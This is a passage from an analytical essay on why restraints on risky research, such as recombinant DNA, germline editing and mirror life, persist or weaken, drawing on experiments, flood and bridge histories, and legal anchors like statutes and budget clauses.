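Obeying a prohibition can also keep people from learning whether they need it, as with the ban on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. This evidence suggests that a restraint will last longest when people learn least about the danger by obeying it, even if all its founders have left.

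### How a warning became a ban

Newcomers can even make a norm stricter. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025) told participants about an island of imaginary creatures called Glerks, for whom purple berries were poisonous. Participants wrote down what a Glerk parent would tell a child. The next generation of participants learned about the island only from one of these summaries, and this continued for four generations. The researchers repeated this with four other dangers, such as caves where tigers lived.

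More and more participants left out the reason, that the berries were poisonous, and wrote only that Glerks should not eat them. Later readers increasingly took this advice for a rule. On a six-point scale, average agreement that the dangerous action was forbidden rose from 3.5 among people who read the original story to 4.3 in the fourth generation. Agreement that Glerks were punished for it rose from 3.2 to 3.8, while belief that it was unsafe fell slightly.

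The turnover hypothesis predicts the opposite, since the people furthest from the original warning were the strictest. But nobody in the experiment wanted a purple berry, whereas a scientist whose next grant depends on a forbidden experiment has a reason to question the rule. A colleague who knows the rule but not its justification may have no good answer.

Somebody also has to tell newcomers that the rule exists. Mesoudi and Whiten describe a game in which successive pairs of players had to coordinate their choices. Pairs who received advice from their predecessors settled into stable conventions, but pairs who saw only a record of earlier choices did not. Example alone may work even less well for passing on a taboo, because a new student has nothing to observe when a laboratory avoids an experiment.

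### Fading and dilution

A simple model makes the turnover hypothesis more precise. Suppose each generation passes on a share *r* of a norm's strength. After *t* generations, *r*^*t* of it remains. If *r* is 0.8, the norm keeps 41% of its strength after four generations.

| Share passed on each time | Left after 4 generations | Left after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 41% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 35% |
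| 0.95 | 81% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 90% |

Small improvements in how well a group teaches its newcomers therefore make a large difference later. But the experiments suggest that *r* varies with the situation. It was clearly below 1 for the exaggerated light, close to 1 once Baum's groups had settled on red, and above 1 for the purple berries. In real life it would also change with each accident or reassuring result. The model also tracks only a taboo's average strength, but one determined person can break a taboo, as He Jiankui did.

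The model also implies slower change than happened with recombinant DNA. If a laboratory's students and junior researchers turn over every five years, and each group passes on 80% of the norm, about 70% of it should remain after eight years. American scientists had removed most of their limits on recombinant DNA by then.

Growth can weaken a norm faster than departures do. Suppose an organisation doubles its staff every year and nobody leaves. The founders make up half the staff after one year, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. If recruits acquire none of the founders' commitment to the norm, average commitment also falls to an eighth of its original level after three years. But if each year's recruits acquire 80% of the average commitment of the people they join, the average falls by only 10% a year, leaving 73% after three years.

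That 80% may be optimistic for an organisation growing so quickly, such as a successful AI company. In Baum's groups, three experienced students taught each newcomer. An organisation that doubles in a year has only one existing employee for each recruit, and after the first year that employee may also be fairly new. But founders usually keep the senior posts, so they have more influence than their share of the staff suggests.

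If turnover loosened the rules on recombinant DNA, it more plausibly did so because newcomers outnumbered the founders than because founders died or retired. Only a few laboratories could do the work in 1973, and thousands were doing it ten years later. But several founders wanted looser rules themselves, which counts against turnover as the explanation.

### When eminent scientists die

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015) tested this idea on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at an average age of 61, while still doing research. It used a database of medical papers to identify the narrow fields in which each scientist had worked, then compared those fields with similar ones whose leading scientists were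 still alive.

After a scientist died, their former co-authors published much less in the field. People who had never written with the scientist published 8.6% more, relative to the comparison fields. Their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited, and many of the authors were new to the field.

Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away while the eminent scientists were alive because they were reluctant to challenge them. The scientists do not seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. After a death, though, fewer outsiders arrived if the scientist's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication. By analogy, a founder's death might make a taboo easier to challenge, but much less so if the founder's allies still ran the relevant committees.

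The analogy is indirect because nobody had forbidden the outsiders' research. They risked failure or a hostile reception, but they could gain a reputation by succeeding. Someone who breaks a taboo may lose a job or a grant even if the experiment works. An eminent scientist may also be the main defender of risky research, and that scientist's death could then strengthen a restraint.

The effect was also modest, at 8.6%. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies found little evidence for Planck's broader claim that established scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than newcomers do. If the same is true of moral opinions about research, replacing old scientists with young ones may change less than people expect.

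### The founders' dates

The table shows what leading founders did when a restraint loosened and what became of those founders later. It includes Mary Warnock's 14-day limit on growing embryos, which is part of the same debate as germline editing.

| Founder | Part in the restraint | Position around the time of loosening | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Watson | Signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA | Wanted to end the moratorium by February 1975 | Died 2025 |
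| Paul Berg | Led the committee that wrote the letter | Doubted by 1977 that he would do it again | Retired 2000, died 2023 |
| Sydney Brenner | Helped to organise Asilomar | Proposed the basis of a more flexible British system in the late 1970s | Died 2019 |
| Maxine Singer | Helped to organise Asilomar | Working at the NIH throughout the main loosening | Died 2024 |
| David Baltimore | Signed the 1974 letter; chaired the organisers of the 2015 germline summit | Proposed voluntary recombinant DNA rules in 1981; chaired the 2018 summit that proposed a pathway to germline trials | Died 2025 |
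| LeRoy Walters | Chaired the NIH gene therapy subcommittee | Asked for a public discussion of germline treatment in 1991 | Retired before the 2017 report |
| Mary Warnock | Chaired the committee behind the 14-day limit | Argued against extending it once scientists could reach it | Died 2019 |
| Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka | Led the 2012 flu pause | Ended it in January 2013 | Won approval for new flu experiments in 2018 |
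| Francis Collins | Ran the NIH during the 2014 funding pause | Still ran it when the pause ended in 2017 | Left the post in 2021 |

The recombinant DNA dates are very hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. All eleven signers of the 1974 letter were alive in 1982, when the main loosening of the rules was complete. The microbiologist Daniel Nathans was the first to die, in 1999. Baltimore's campaign for voluntary rules shows that the founders had not lost interest or influence either.

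Germline editing fits the hypothesis better. In 2017, thirty-five years after the presidential commission's 1982 report, an American committee decided that trials could be acceptable. Morris Abram, who chaired the commission, had died in 2000, and new people had replaced most of its members in the debate. Berg's support for the 2019 call for a moratorium also fits, since one would expect a surviving founder to defend an old restraint against younger colleagues.

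But CRISPR appeared during those thirty-five years, and without it experts would have had little reason to set conditions for trials. The restraint that scientists proposed in 2015 is a clearer test, because it loosened within two years. The founding generation was evidently able to change its own position. Alta Charo, a law professor, was in the group that discouraged clinical use in early 2015, and she then co-chaired the 2017 committee that dropped the requirement for broad societal consensus. Baltimore chaired the summits before and after that change.

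The 14-day limit comes closest to the predicted pattern. Warnock, who had defended it, died in March 2019, two years before the International Society for Stem Cell Research relaxed its guidelines. But scientists had begun asking for a longer limit while she was alive to oppose them, and the British statute did not change after her death.

The flu researchers who paused their gain-of-function work ended the pause themselves. The 2014 funding pause is a less clear case because a new administration took office before the NIH lifted it, although the outgoing one had already planned what would replace the pause. The strictest rules came later, under an NIH director who had played no part in the earlier restraints, so newcomers can tighten rules as well as loosen them.

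### What the dates leave open

These cases show that a restraint can loosen before its founders leave, but they don't show that the founders' departure has no effect. In all three, somebody loosened the rules. A restraint that survived its founders' deaths unchanged would not be among them, nor would one that lasted for decades and collapsed a year after the last founder retired. So we can't use these cases to estimate how often restraints survive turnover.

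Early loosening also hides slower changes. The founders relaxed most of the recombinant DNA rules themselves, which left less for later generations to weaken. If the rules had stayed strict until 1990, the founders' successors might well have lost patience with them. The cases also aren't independent, because Berg and Baltimore were prominent in two of them and the flu researchers borrowed partly from the 1974 moratorium.

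A better test would start with a list of restraints compiled by someone who didn't know which ones had lasted. Researchers could then compare those that lost a leading founder with similar ones whose founders stayed, much as Azoulay and colleagues compared scientific fields. Sudden deaths would be more informative than resignations. A founder may resign because colleagues have already stopped respecting the restraint, and blaming the departure for the loosening that follows would then be a mistake.

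## How long the memory of a harm lasts

For about 25 years after a catastrophic flood, people founding villages in the Czech lands chose higher ground than before. The next generation built closer to the water again. The taboo on germline editing may likewise have weakened as memories of eugenics faded, but forgetting explains little about the recombinant DNA case.

### Witnesses and records

People who lived through a disaster can tell others what it was like. This living memory ends, at the latest, when the last witness dies. Everything else a community keeps, such as chronicles, lessons, memorials and annual ceremonies, is distant memory. It can last for centuries, but it may not change what people do. Jan Vansina, a historian of oral tradition, put the boundary between living and distant memory at no more than three generations.

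The memory of a harm can lose its influence long before the last witness dies. Witnesses misremember, and the people they tell hear about the fear without having felt it. Younger people may find the warnings boring or ridiculous. Witnesses also retire, after which they have less say over where a town builds or what a laboratory does.

Even people who never leave a field can forget a harm, though their forgetting can be mistaken for an effect of turnover. A scientist who signed a moratorium may worry less about the danger twenty years later.

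### Seven floods

*How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?* (Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka, 2019) provides the best evidence on how long caution lasts. It covers 1,293 towns and villages founded around the time of seven extreme floods between 1118 and 1845. A flood counted as extreme if the Vltava, the river that runs through Prague, carried more than 4,000 cubic metres of water a second, compared with about 145 normally.

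For each flood, the researchers compared how high settlements stood above the nearest watercourse, using settlements from the 25 years before the flood and from the two 25-year periods after it. Settlements from the first period after the flood stood higher than those from before it, and those from the second were back to about the earlier height. A statistical model with a rise and a fall fitted the data better than one with a steady trend (p = 0.015). The researchers found no further significant trend in height in the third and fourth periods.

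These statistics show the shape of the change more reliably than its size. A second measure, the share of new settlements inside the zone that a once-a-century flood would cover, gave less clear results. Only 252 settlements lay in valleys with a mapped flood zone, and the share did not differ significantly before and after floods (p = 0.51). Between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, people built roughly 10–15% of new settlements in flood zones even after a major flood.

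The study also lacked a good comparison group. Fanta and colleagues used the rest of the Czech Republic as a control area, but settlements there also moved uphill after the floods, and by more than those near the Vltava. The researchers think this happened because many of the floods hit much of Central Europe. That is plausible, but it leaves no unflooded region to show what settlers would have done without a flood.

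We also do not know that the witnesses' deaths caused the return to the river. The researchers sorted settlements into 25-year periods, so they could not tell whether caution lasted fifteen years or thirty-five. They had no records of who chose each site. A child who saw a flood at ten would have been between 35 and 60 during the second period, when people were already building lower down. Perhaps caution faded once witnesses were no longer in charge, even if some were still alive.

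The settlers may have remembered the last great flood and still chosen to live by the river, because they needed water every day and a great flood came only once in several generations. Safe land also became scarcer as the population grew.

Written records did not keep people away from the water. Chroniclers described the floods, but settlers seem to have known only that they should build higher, not how high. Systematic flood mapping did not begin until the twentieth century. One result hints that people did learn over longer periods, since the typical height of settlements founded near the Vltava after a flood rose over the centuries (a correlation of 0.77 with the order of the floods). But this may be because later settlers moved into hillier country.

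A research field can probably remember a harm better than medieval villagers could, because it can write down exactly which experiments are dangerous and why. The 1976 recombinant DNA guidelines did this in great detail. Such a record is much more useful than a general memory that a subject once frightened people.

### An equation for forgetting

Hydrologists have built models of how a town's fear of floods rises and falls. In Viglione, Di Baldassarre and colleagues (2014), in *Insights from socio-hydrology modelling on dealing with flood risk*, a town's awareness of risk, *M*, jumps at each flood by an amount *S*, which depends on how much of the town the flood destroyed. Between floods, awareness declines at a constant proportional rate, *μ*:

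d*M*/d*t* = −*μM*, so *M*(*t*) = *M*₀e^(−*μt*)

*M*₀ is awareness just after the flood and *t* is the time since then. Awareness halves every 0.693/*μ* years, if *μ* is a yearly rate.

Suppose the half-life is 25 years and a flood destroys 40% of a town that had no earlier memory of flooding. Awareness jumps to 0.4, then falls to 0.2 after 25 years and 0.1 after 50. If the same flood returns in year 50, awareness rises to 0.5, because the new 0.4 adds to the 0.1 that remains from the first flood.

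Now suppose people stay off the riverbank only while awareness is above 0.1. They will stay away for 50 years. A flood twice as destructive would add only one more half-life, or 25 years, while forgetting half as fast would double the half-life and add 50 years.

Safety measures can also shorten the memory. In the model, awareness jumps less after a flood if the town raises its levees, because people feel protected. If the jump is halved, awareness starts at the level it would otherwise have fallen to after 25 years. Sealed laboratories and disabled bacteria may have had a similar effect on biologists, who had less reason to dwell on a danger they thought they had contained.

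A longer memory isn't always better. Viglione and colleagues simulated 1,000 random flood histories for each combination of attitudes. Forgetful, risk-taking towns built beside the river, and floods ruined them. Very cautious towns that hardly forgot moved so far away that their economies shrank. A research restraint can do similar harm if the fear outlasts the danger.

Luck also affected whether towns with identical attitudes prospered or collapsed, because some outcomes depended on when the floods came. In one example, a long period without floods while the town was small let people settle too close to the water.

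The researchers did not fit this model to the history of a real town, and they assumed a constant rate of forgetting. Caution might instead hold steady and then drop when a new generation takes over. The Czech data are grouped into 25-year blocks, so they can't show which of these patterns is right.

### Bridges every thirty years

Engineers have also described a generational pattern. In 1977 Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker examined 143 structural accidents and noticed that a few famous bridge failures had happened about thirty years apart. Brady, a forensic structural engineer, summarises the causes of those failures.

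| Year | Bridge | Type | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, Britain | Cast-iron girder with wrought-iron ties | Beams buckled sideways |
| 1879 | Tay, Britain | Truss | The design allowed for too little wind |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Cantilever | Compressed parts buckled during construction |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | Suspension | A light, narrow deck oscillated in the wind |
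| 1970 | Milford Haven, Britain, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | Steel plates buckled during construction |

In each case, engineers had used a type of bridge successfully for years and then extended the design until a factor that had been minor caused a collapse. Sibly and Walker thought that designers had forgotten the basis of their methods and therefore their limits. They suggested that thirty years might be long enough for a "communication gap" to open between generations, but offered the timing only as a point for discussion.

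Henry Petroski, an engineering professor at Duke University, popularised the theory that it takes thirty years for new engineers to emerge and ignore the old lessons, according to Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of*.

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge fits this reading best. In the 1850s John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, knew wind could destroy a suspension bridge with a flexible deck. He studied earlier collapses and added stiffening trusses and extra cables. These worked so well that later designers stopped thinking about the danger and gradually left out the trusses and cables. The Tacoma Narrows deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, against 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge. It collapsed in a 42-mile-per-hour wind, and engineers put stiffening trusses on its replacement. Roebling had written about the danger, but the designers of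 1940 had either not absorbed his warning or thought it out of date.

The cycle is much less convincing as a general law. It rests on five dates picked from a much longer list of accidents, and it did badly when Petroski used it to make a prediction. In the early 1990s he expected a major failure around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs directly from its towers. No such bridge fell. In American Scientist (2004), he instead counted two footbridges, in Paris and London, that had swayed alarmingly under pedestrians and had to close soon after opening, though neither would have qualified for the original list.

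When a bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, Petroski told Discover that the date "might still be in the range". Brady reports that he later excluded it because undersized connecting plates had caused the collapse, not a new type of behaviour. His reason was consistent with Sibly and Walker's theory. But the cycle is very hard to disprove if a swaying footbridge can fit it and a disaster seven years late might have. Petroski named 2030 as the next test.

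The generational explanation also has a problem with the cases that do fit, because the bridges were of different types and failed in different ways. An engineer at Quebec who vividly remembered the Tay disaster would have worried about wind, which did not cause the Quebec collapse. The Dee Bridge collapse can be explained without a generation gap. The official who approved the bridge in 1846, a year before it fell, disliked the design but virtually admitted that he had passed it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working. A historian quoted in American Scientist blames "group myopia" among the most distinguished engineers of the day.

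Success itself could have produced this confidence. Petroski similarly told *Discover* that if the *Titanic* had happened to miss the iceberg, people would have praised its design and built bigger liners, perhaps without lifeboats.

Forgetting should depend mainly on how many years have passed since the last disaster, while overconfidence should depend on how many times people have taken a risk without harm. Confidence can therefore grow very quickly in a busy field. Biologists' millions of harmless recombinant clones gave them good reason for confidence, but only in the kinds of experiment they had done. A long safety record with weakened *E. coli* is little evidence about an altered flu virus, just as short bridges had been little evidence about long ones.

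### Eugenics and the harm that never came

By the time scientists began to discuss editing human embryos, governments had already tried to control human heredity by force. More than thirty American states passed compulsory sterilisation laws in the twentieth century, and doctors sterilised over 60,000 people under them. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 people and went on to murder disabled patients.

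Some of the first opponents of germline editing remembered these events as adults. Morris Abram, who chaired the presidential commission that reported in 1982, had worked on the prosecution staff at the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders. In 1980 the heads of three American religious organisations wrote to President Carter about genetic engineering, warning that history showed there would always be people who wanted to correct others by genetic means.

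The dates fit the idea of living memory rather well. Someone who was 20 in 1945 was 57 when the commission reported, and 92 in 2017, when an American committee accepted the possibility of germline trials. By then almost everyone who had been an adult under the Nazis had died or retired. Seventy-two years is just under Vansina's limit of three generations, if a generation is 25 years.

But 1945 is only one possible starting point. American doctors were still sterilising people under these laws in the 1970s, and in 2013 North Carolina voted to compensate surviving victims, so many witnesses were still alive when experts loosened their position. If we can choose whichever starting date suits the theory, we can adjust the theory to fit the evidence, as we can with the bridge cycle.

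The experts who changed the rules hadn't forgotten eugenics either. Many defenders of germline editing argue that the great wrong of eugenics was coercion, and that parents who choose to prevent a disease are doing something different. This is a new judgement about a harm people still remember, and it is open to challenge because parents can feel pressure even when no law forces them to edit. In Pew Research Center's *Americans are closely divided over editing a baby's genes* (2022), 73% of US adults thought most parents would feel pressured to edit if the practice became widespread.

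Recombinant DNA research had no victims to remember. In the flood model, a town that has never had a flood has no awareness of risk, so the model cannot explain why scientists adopted the moratorium. If we treat their worry as a shock with a half-life of 25 years, 80% of it should have remained after eight years, but by then they had removed most of the rules.

The gain-of-function rules were loosened even sooner, in 2017, three years after the laboratory accidents of 2014. At the same half-life, 92% of the alarm would have remained. Politicians may forget faster than villagers, but if we pick a new half-life for every case, the equation will fit anything. The tightening of the rules after COVID-19 is better evidence that a fresh alarm can restore caution.

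### Support for germline editing by age

If memories of eugenics sustain opposition to germline editing, older people should be more opposed. Several surveys find this difference. Pew Research Center's *Biotechnology Research Viewed With Caution Globally* (2020) reports that younger adults are often more supportive of gene editing. According to Courthouse News, the survey covered more than 32,000 people, and 70% accepted editing a baby to prevent serious illness. In *A CRISPR New World*, a 2017 survey of 2,493 Americans, older people supported research on human genetic modification, but less strongly than younger people.

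More recent surveys suggest that the age gap is small. Ormond, Kijewski and colleagues (2026), in *Views of the Swiss public towards gene editing*, analysed survey answers from 3,855 people in autumn 2023. They found that 57% agreed with editing embryos to prevent a life-threatening disease, compared with 76% for editing children or adults to cure one. People aged 45 to 54 were less supportive of medical editing, of embryos or patients, than those aged 18 to 24 (p = 0.028). The study reports no such difference for the over-65s, who should be the most opposed if memory explains the opposition. The one difference may be due to chance, because the study made many comparisons and did not correct for them.

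Solomon, Chin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,939 adults in the United States for *Which religious and personal characteristics predict attitudes toward gene editing?* The correlation between age and support for gene editing was −0.06, so age accounted for less than half of one per cent of the variation in support. Older people were very slightly less concerned about gene editing. The question about support did not distinguish between editing embryos and editing patients, which could hide a larger age gap on germline editing alone.

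None of these surveys can separate the effects of age and generation. If 60-year-olds are more cautious than 20-year-olds, it may be because they grew up when eugenics was a fresher memory, or because people become more cautious as they get older. In a single survey, everyone aged 60 was born at about the same time, so its results fit both explanations. Researchers would need to ask people born in the same years the same question repeatedly over several decades. Even then, they would have to make assumptions about the effects of events such as the arrival of CRISPR, which affect every age group at once.

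Pew Research Center asked Americans similar questions in 2016 and 2022, and both times 48% said they would want gene editing to reduce their own baby's risk of serious disease. This suggests opinion isn't changing quickly, but six years is too short to rule out a generational change. If a tenth of the adult population were replaced in that time, and the newcomers were 20 percentage points more supportive than the people they replaced, overall support would rise by only two points.

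The surveys were also done too late to test personal memories of the Nazi period. The oldest people in the Swiss survey were 72, so they were born in about 1951, after it ended. When Ormond and colleagues asked whether gene editing is eugenics, 26% agreed, 22% disagreed and 52% chose the neutral answer. Of the 18 statements about gene editing, this one had the largest neutral share and was skipped by the most people. Many of these people may not have known what "eugenics" meant. Far more people, 58%, thought it was a problem to make decisions for future people who do not yet exist, an objection that doesn't require any knowledge of history.

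## Which institutions keep a restraint in force

Laws and offices can keep a restraint in force long after the people who argued for it have left. For example, when voters in an American state narrowly approve a policy, it has almost an 80% chance of being in force a century later. Some laws and offices are much easier to undo than others, and those that are hard to undo can also preserve a mistaken restraint.

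### A judgement that belongs to an office

Jacobs and Campbell's false tradition about the drifting light faded within a few generations. In 1977 the sociologist Lynne Zucker used the same illusion to test whether an institution could make such a tradition last. Each participant sat in the dark with someone more experienced, who exaggerated how far the light seemed to move. The participant then took the experienced role with the next newcomer, so the judgement passed down a chain.

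Zucker varied what participants believed about the person beside them. In one condition, this was just another individual. In another, she said that both belonged to an organisation. In a third, the experienced person also held an office there, with the title of light operator.

In separate experiments she tested how faithfully people passed the judgement on, and whether they kept to it when they judged again later or when someone new gave different estimates. Belonging to an organisation helped on all three counts, and the office of light operator helped most, although it carried no power to punish anyone. The title seems to have worked by suggesting that the estimate went with the job, whoever held it.

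A decade later, Zucker (1987) argued in *Institutional Theories of Organization* that penalties tend to weaken a rule of this kind, because using them implies that people have attractive alternatives. If so, the threat of losing grants could weaken the July 2026 pathogen policy, which relies heavily on it. But governments usually add penalties where people are already tempted to break a rule, so the penalties may be a result of the rule's weakness rather than its cause. Zucker's participants, like the people who read about the purple berries, had no such temptation.

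Zucker lists a simpler competing explanation for results like hers, which is that people may assume an office holder is better informed. If so, an office preserves a judgement only while newcomers think its holder is an expert. A biosafety committee that researchers regard as ignorant or political would lose this advantage, even if it kept the same powers.

Institutions can also support one another. Zucker gives the example of a college that can't easily replace grades with written comments unless graduate schools agree to admit students without grades. A research restraint has similar protection if funders, journals and universities all require it, because a researcher then gains little by persuading just one of them to drop it. But organisations sometimes adopt a rule to satisfy outsiders without letting it affect their work, so a restraint can remain in the written rules after people have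 stopped following it.

### How long laws last

Old laws might survive only because people still agree with them, so their age alone is weak evidence that passing a law makes a lasting difference. To address this problem, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff followed more than 800 policies that American states put to a referendum after 1900, all of which passed or failed by no more than 2.5 percentage points. A policy that gets 50.5% of the vote is probably about as popular as one that gets 49.5%, so any large difference in what later happens to them should come from the result of the vote.

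After 100 years, just under 80% of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had barely failed. The gap narrowed in the first few decades, when some of the defeated policies passed at a later attempt, but hardly at all after that. Smaller samples of congressional legislation and of referendums in other countries showed a similar pattern.

Freitas-Groff found that loss of attention best explained why the policies in the data persisted. Interest in a subject is unusually high when a referendum happens, but afterwards most people think about something else, so nobody makes the effort to repeal the policy. Freitas-Groff found no sign that people came to like a policy because it had passed. When people forget why they worried about an experiment, an informal taboo against it weakens, but the same forgetting can protect a legal restraint, because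 a statute stays in force until someone cares enough to repeal it.

Restrictions on recombinant DNA research might have lasted longer if Congress had passed either of the bills that cleared their committees. The biologists who relaxed the NIH guidelines would then have had to persuade legislators who had lost interest in the subject to change the law.

These estimates probably exaggerate how long a research ban would last. Policies that were likely to attract attention after the vote persisted somewhat less, and every advance in embryo editing draws attention to the laws against it. When a policy that was easy to adjust by degrees, such as a tax, was defeated, a weaker version often passed later. Legislators can also adjust germline bans by degrees, by adding exceptions one at a time. Freitas-Groff guesses that company policies and cultural norms don't last as long as laws, but there are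 no comparable estimates for them.

Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, offer a different theory, in which people who benefit from a policy make decisions that increase its value to them and will then pay more to keep it. A farmer who buys equipment for a subsidised crop then has more to lose if the subsidy ends. A ban on editing embryos could last for the same reason if fertility clinics invested in embryo screening because editing was unavailable. Freitas-Groff did not find that policies build their own support, which counts against the theory as a general explanation, but the theory may still hold where a few companies have a lot of money at stake.

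### Comparing anchors

How firmly an institution holds a restraint in place depends partly on who can undo it, how many people must agree to do so, whether it lapses unless renewed, and whom it binds. These factors vary a good deal even among restraints on the same kind of research.

| Anchor | Who can undo it | Agreement needed | Lapses by itself? | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional statement | The society that issued it | The society's leaders | No | Nobody, legally |
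| Funding condition, such as the NIH guidelines | The agency | Its director, usually after public comment | No | Institutions that take the money |
| US budget clause on heritable editing | Congress | Both houses and the president, every year, to keep it | Yes | Anyone who needs the FDA's permission for a trial |
| UK embryo law | Parliament | A majority in both houses to change it | No | Everyone in the country |
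| Oviedo Convention | Each member state, for itself | One government to leave | No | About thirty states |

Both the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research and a British statute have included the 14-day limit on growing embryos. Scientists had much the same arguments for relaxing the limit in each. The society could change its own guidelines, and did so in 2021, while the British statute still stands.

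British law treats changes to nuclear DNA more strictly than changes to mitochondria. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act allows a clinic to implant only a "permitted" embryo, whose DNA must be unaltered. Anyone who breaks this rule can go to prison for up to ten years. In 2008 Parliament amended the Act to let ministers propose regulations allowing treatment for mitochondrial disease. They did so in 2015, and both houses approved the regulations, the Commons by 382 votes to 128. The power does not cover editing nuclear DNA, so allowing that would need a new Act.

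The Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on biomedicine from 1997, has the widest reach. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if the aim is not to alter the genome of any descendants. But the treaty binds governments, which must apply it through their own laws, and Britain and Germany never joined. A member can leave with about three months' notice, which is quicker than passing most statutes, although a government that left to permit edited babies would attract a lot of attention and would usually have to change its domestic law too.

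### The clause that Congress has to renew

The American restraint on germline trials looks the weakest of the legal restraints. Since December 2015, the legislation that funds the FDA has barred the agency from using its money to acknowledge applications for trials that involve intentionally creating or modifying a human embryo to include a heritable genetic change. The law treats any such application as not received.

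The second part matters because a company may begin an American drug trial 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency objects. If Congress had only stopped the FDA from reviewing applications for germline trials, a company might have argued that the 30 days had passed without an objection. Because the second part treats these applications as never received, the 30 days never begin.

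Congress has to renew the clause every year, and it has done so in each full-year act since 2015. The act it passed in November 2025 funded the FDA until 30 September 2026. After that date, the restraint depends on a new act that repeats the clause or on a stopgap, which normally carries over the previous year's conditions. If the clause lapsed, the FDA could consider applications for germline trials again, but it could still refuse them all.

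A clause that must be renewed every year can last because people who draft a budget usually start from last year's text, and anyone who removes the clause has to defend the decision. In May 2019 a House subcommittee left the clause out of its draft, but the full committee put it back within two weeks. Congress has also renewed an older clause, which bars federal money for research that destroys human embryos, every year since 1996, under presidents and congressional majorities of both parties.

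The clause blocks trials of mitochondrial replacement as well as trials of nuclear DNA editing, but it does not apply to clinics in other countries. In 2016 John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, announced the birth of a boy after mitochondrial replacement. His team had moved the mother's DNA into a donor's egg in New York and then transferred the embryo to her in Mexico. The FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the technique only after the child was born.

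### What counts as a ban

The 2020 survey of 96 countries found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but it counted statutes, guidelines and treaty commitments together. A country whose only prohibition is a health ministry's guideline could reverse it quickly, while one with a criminal statute and a treaty obligation would have to undo both. The other 21 countries had relevant policies but no prohibition. Some of them had probably never considered the question, so the lack of a prohibition is not evidence that they approve.

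South Africa's case suggests that even a careful survey can be wrong about what the law forbids. In May 2024 the country's health department published new research ethics guidelines that list conditions for research on heritable genome editing, including a strong medical justification, close ethical oversight, long-term monitoring and compliance with the law. That October the philosopher Françoise Baylis and the sociologist Katie Hasson, who had worked on the 2020 survey, wrote that South Africa appeared to be the first country to explicitly permit heritable editing.

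Whether South Africa's guidelines can allow a pregnancy with an edited embryo depends on how an older statute is read. Section 57 of the National Health Act forbids manipulating genetic material, including that of embryos, "for the purpose of the reproductive cloning of a human being". Donrich Thaldar, a South African law professor, has argued that this ban applies only to cloning. But the Act defines reproductive cloning as manipulating genetic material in order to reproduce a human being, which could also describe making an edited baby. If that broader reading is right, such a pregnancy is ruled out, because the guidelines cannot override the statute and they require compliance with the law.

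Both sides have a reasonable argument from the text, and no court appears to have settled the dispute. The guidelines may matter anyway, because an ethics committee reviewing a proposal will probably look at them first, and they now list conditions to meet where a researcher might have expected a refusal.

### Mirror life

The restraints described so far mostly concern things researchers could already do, or soon could. Biologists have recently tried to establish one much earlier, for an organism that nobody knows how to make.

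Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth makes its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins and short pieces of mirror-image DNA, which interest drug developers because the body's enzymes break them down slowly. A living mirror cell would need thousands of such parts working together.

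The same resistance to enzymes could make a mirror bacterium dangerous. An immune system recognises many microbes by the shape of their molecules, and it might not detect reversed ones. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not reproduce in a mirror cell, and many predators could not digest it. Most sugars in nature would have the wrong form for a mirror bacterium to use, but some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness. A strain that could live on those might spread through soil, water, animals and people with little to stop it.

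In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 other scientists described this danger in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, an article in *Science* accompanied by a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought mirror bacteria were probably at least ten years away. They recommended that nobody create them, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and asked funders not to support work towards creating them. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped that work.

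Others have since proposed firmer arrangements. Participants at a February 2025 meeting marking fifty years since Asilomar discussed mirror life, and conferences in Paris and Manchester followed that year. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The restraint still rests mainly on professional statements, the weakest anchor in the table.

The hardest practical question has been where to stop. A ban on finished mirror cells would apply only at the last step, when a laboratory might already have everything it needed to make one. An earlier boundary could be the mirror ribosome, which would let researchers make long mirror proteins easily but would also be useful for drugs. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror-image enzymes, has objected to treating research on molecules as though it were research on organisms. The objection has some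 merit because the molecules cannot reproduce, but each useful molecule also brings researchers closer to making a mirror cell.

Coate and Morris's theory helps explain an advantage of acting early. If funders refuse to pay for mirror cells now, fewer scientists will train to make them and fewer companies will depend on them, so fewer people will have a reason to campaign against the restraint. By contrast, when molecular biologists wrote the recombinant DNA guidelines, many laboratories were impatient to begin experiments.

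Early restraint also requires researchers to give up little, as the 14-day rule on embryo research did for decades, so their agreement is weak evidence of commitment. A government that wanted a lasting restraint on mirror cells would do better to pass a law before anyone can make them than to rely on today's consensus.

Researchers can collect some of the evidence that would justify changing their minds without making anything alive. They can expose immune cells to mirror-image molecules and see whether the cells respond.

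### When the rule is wrong

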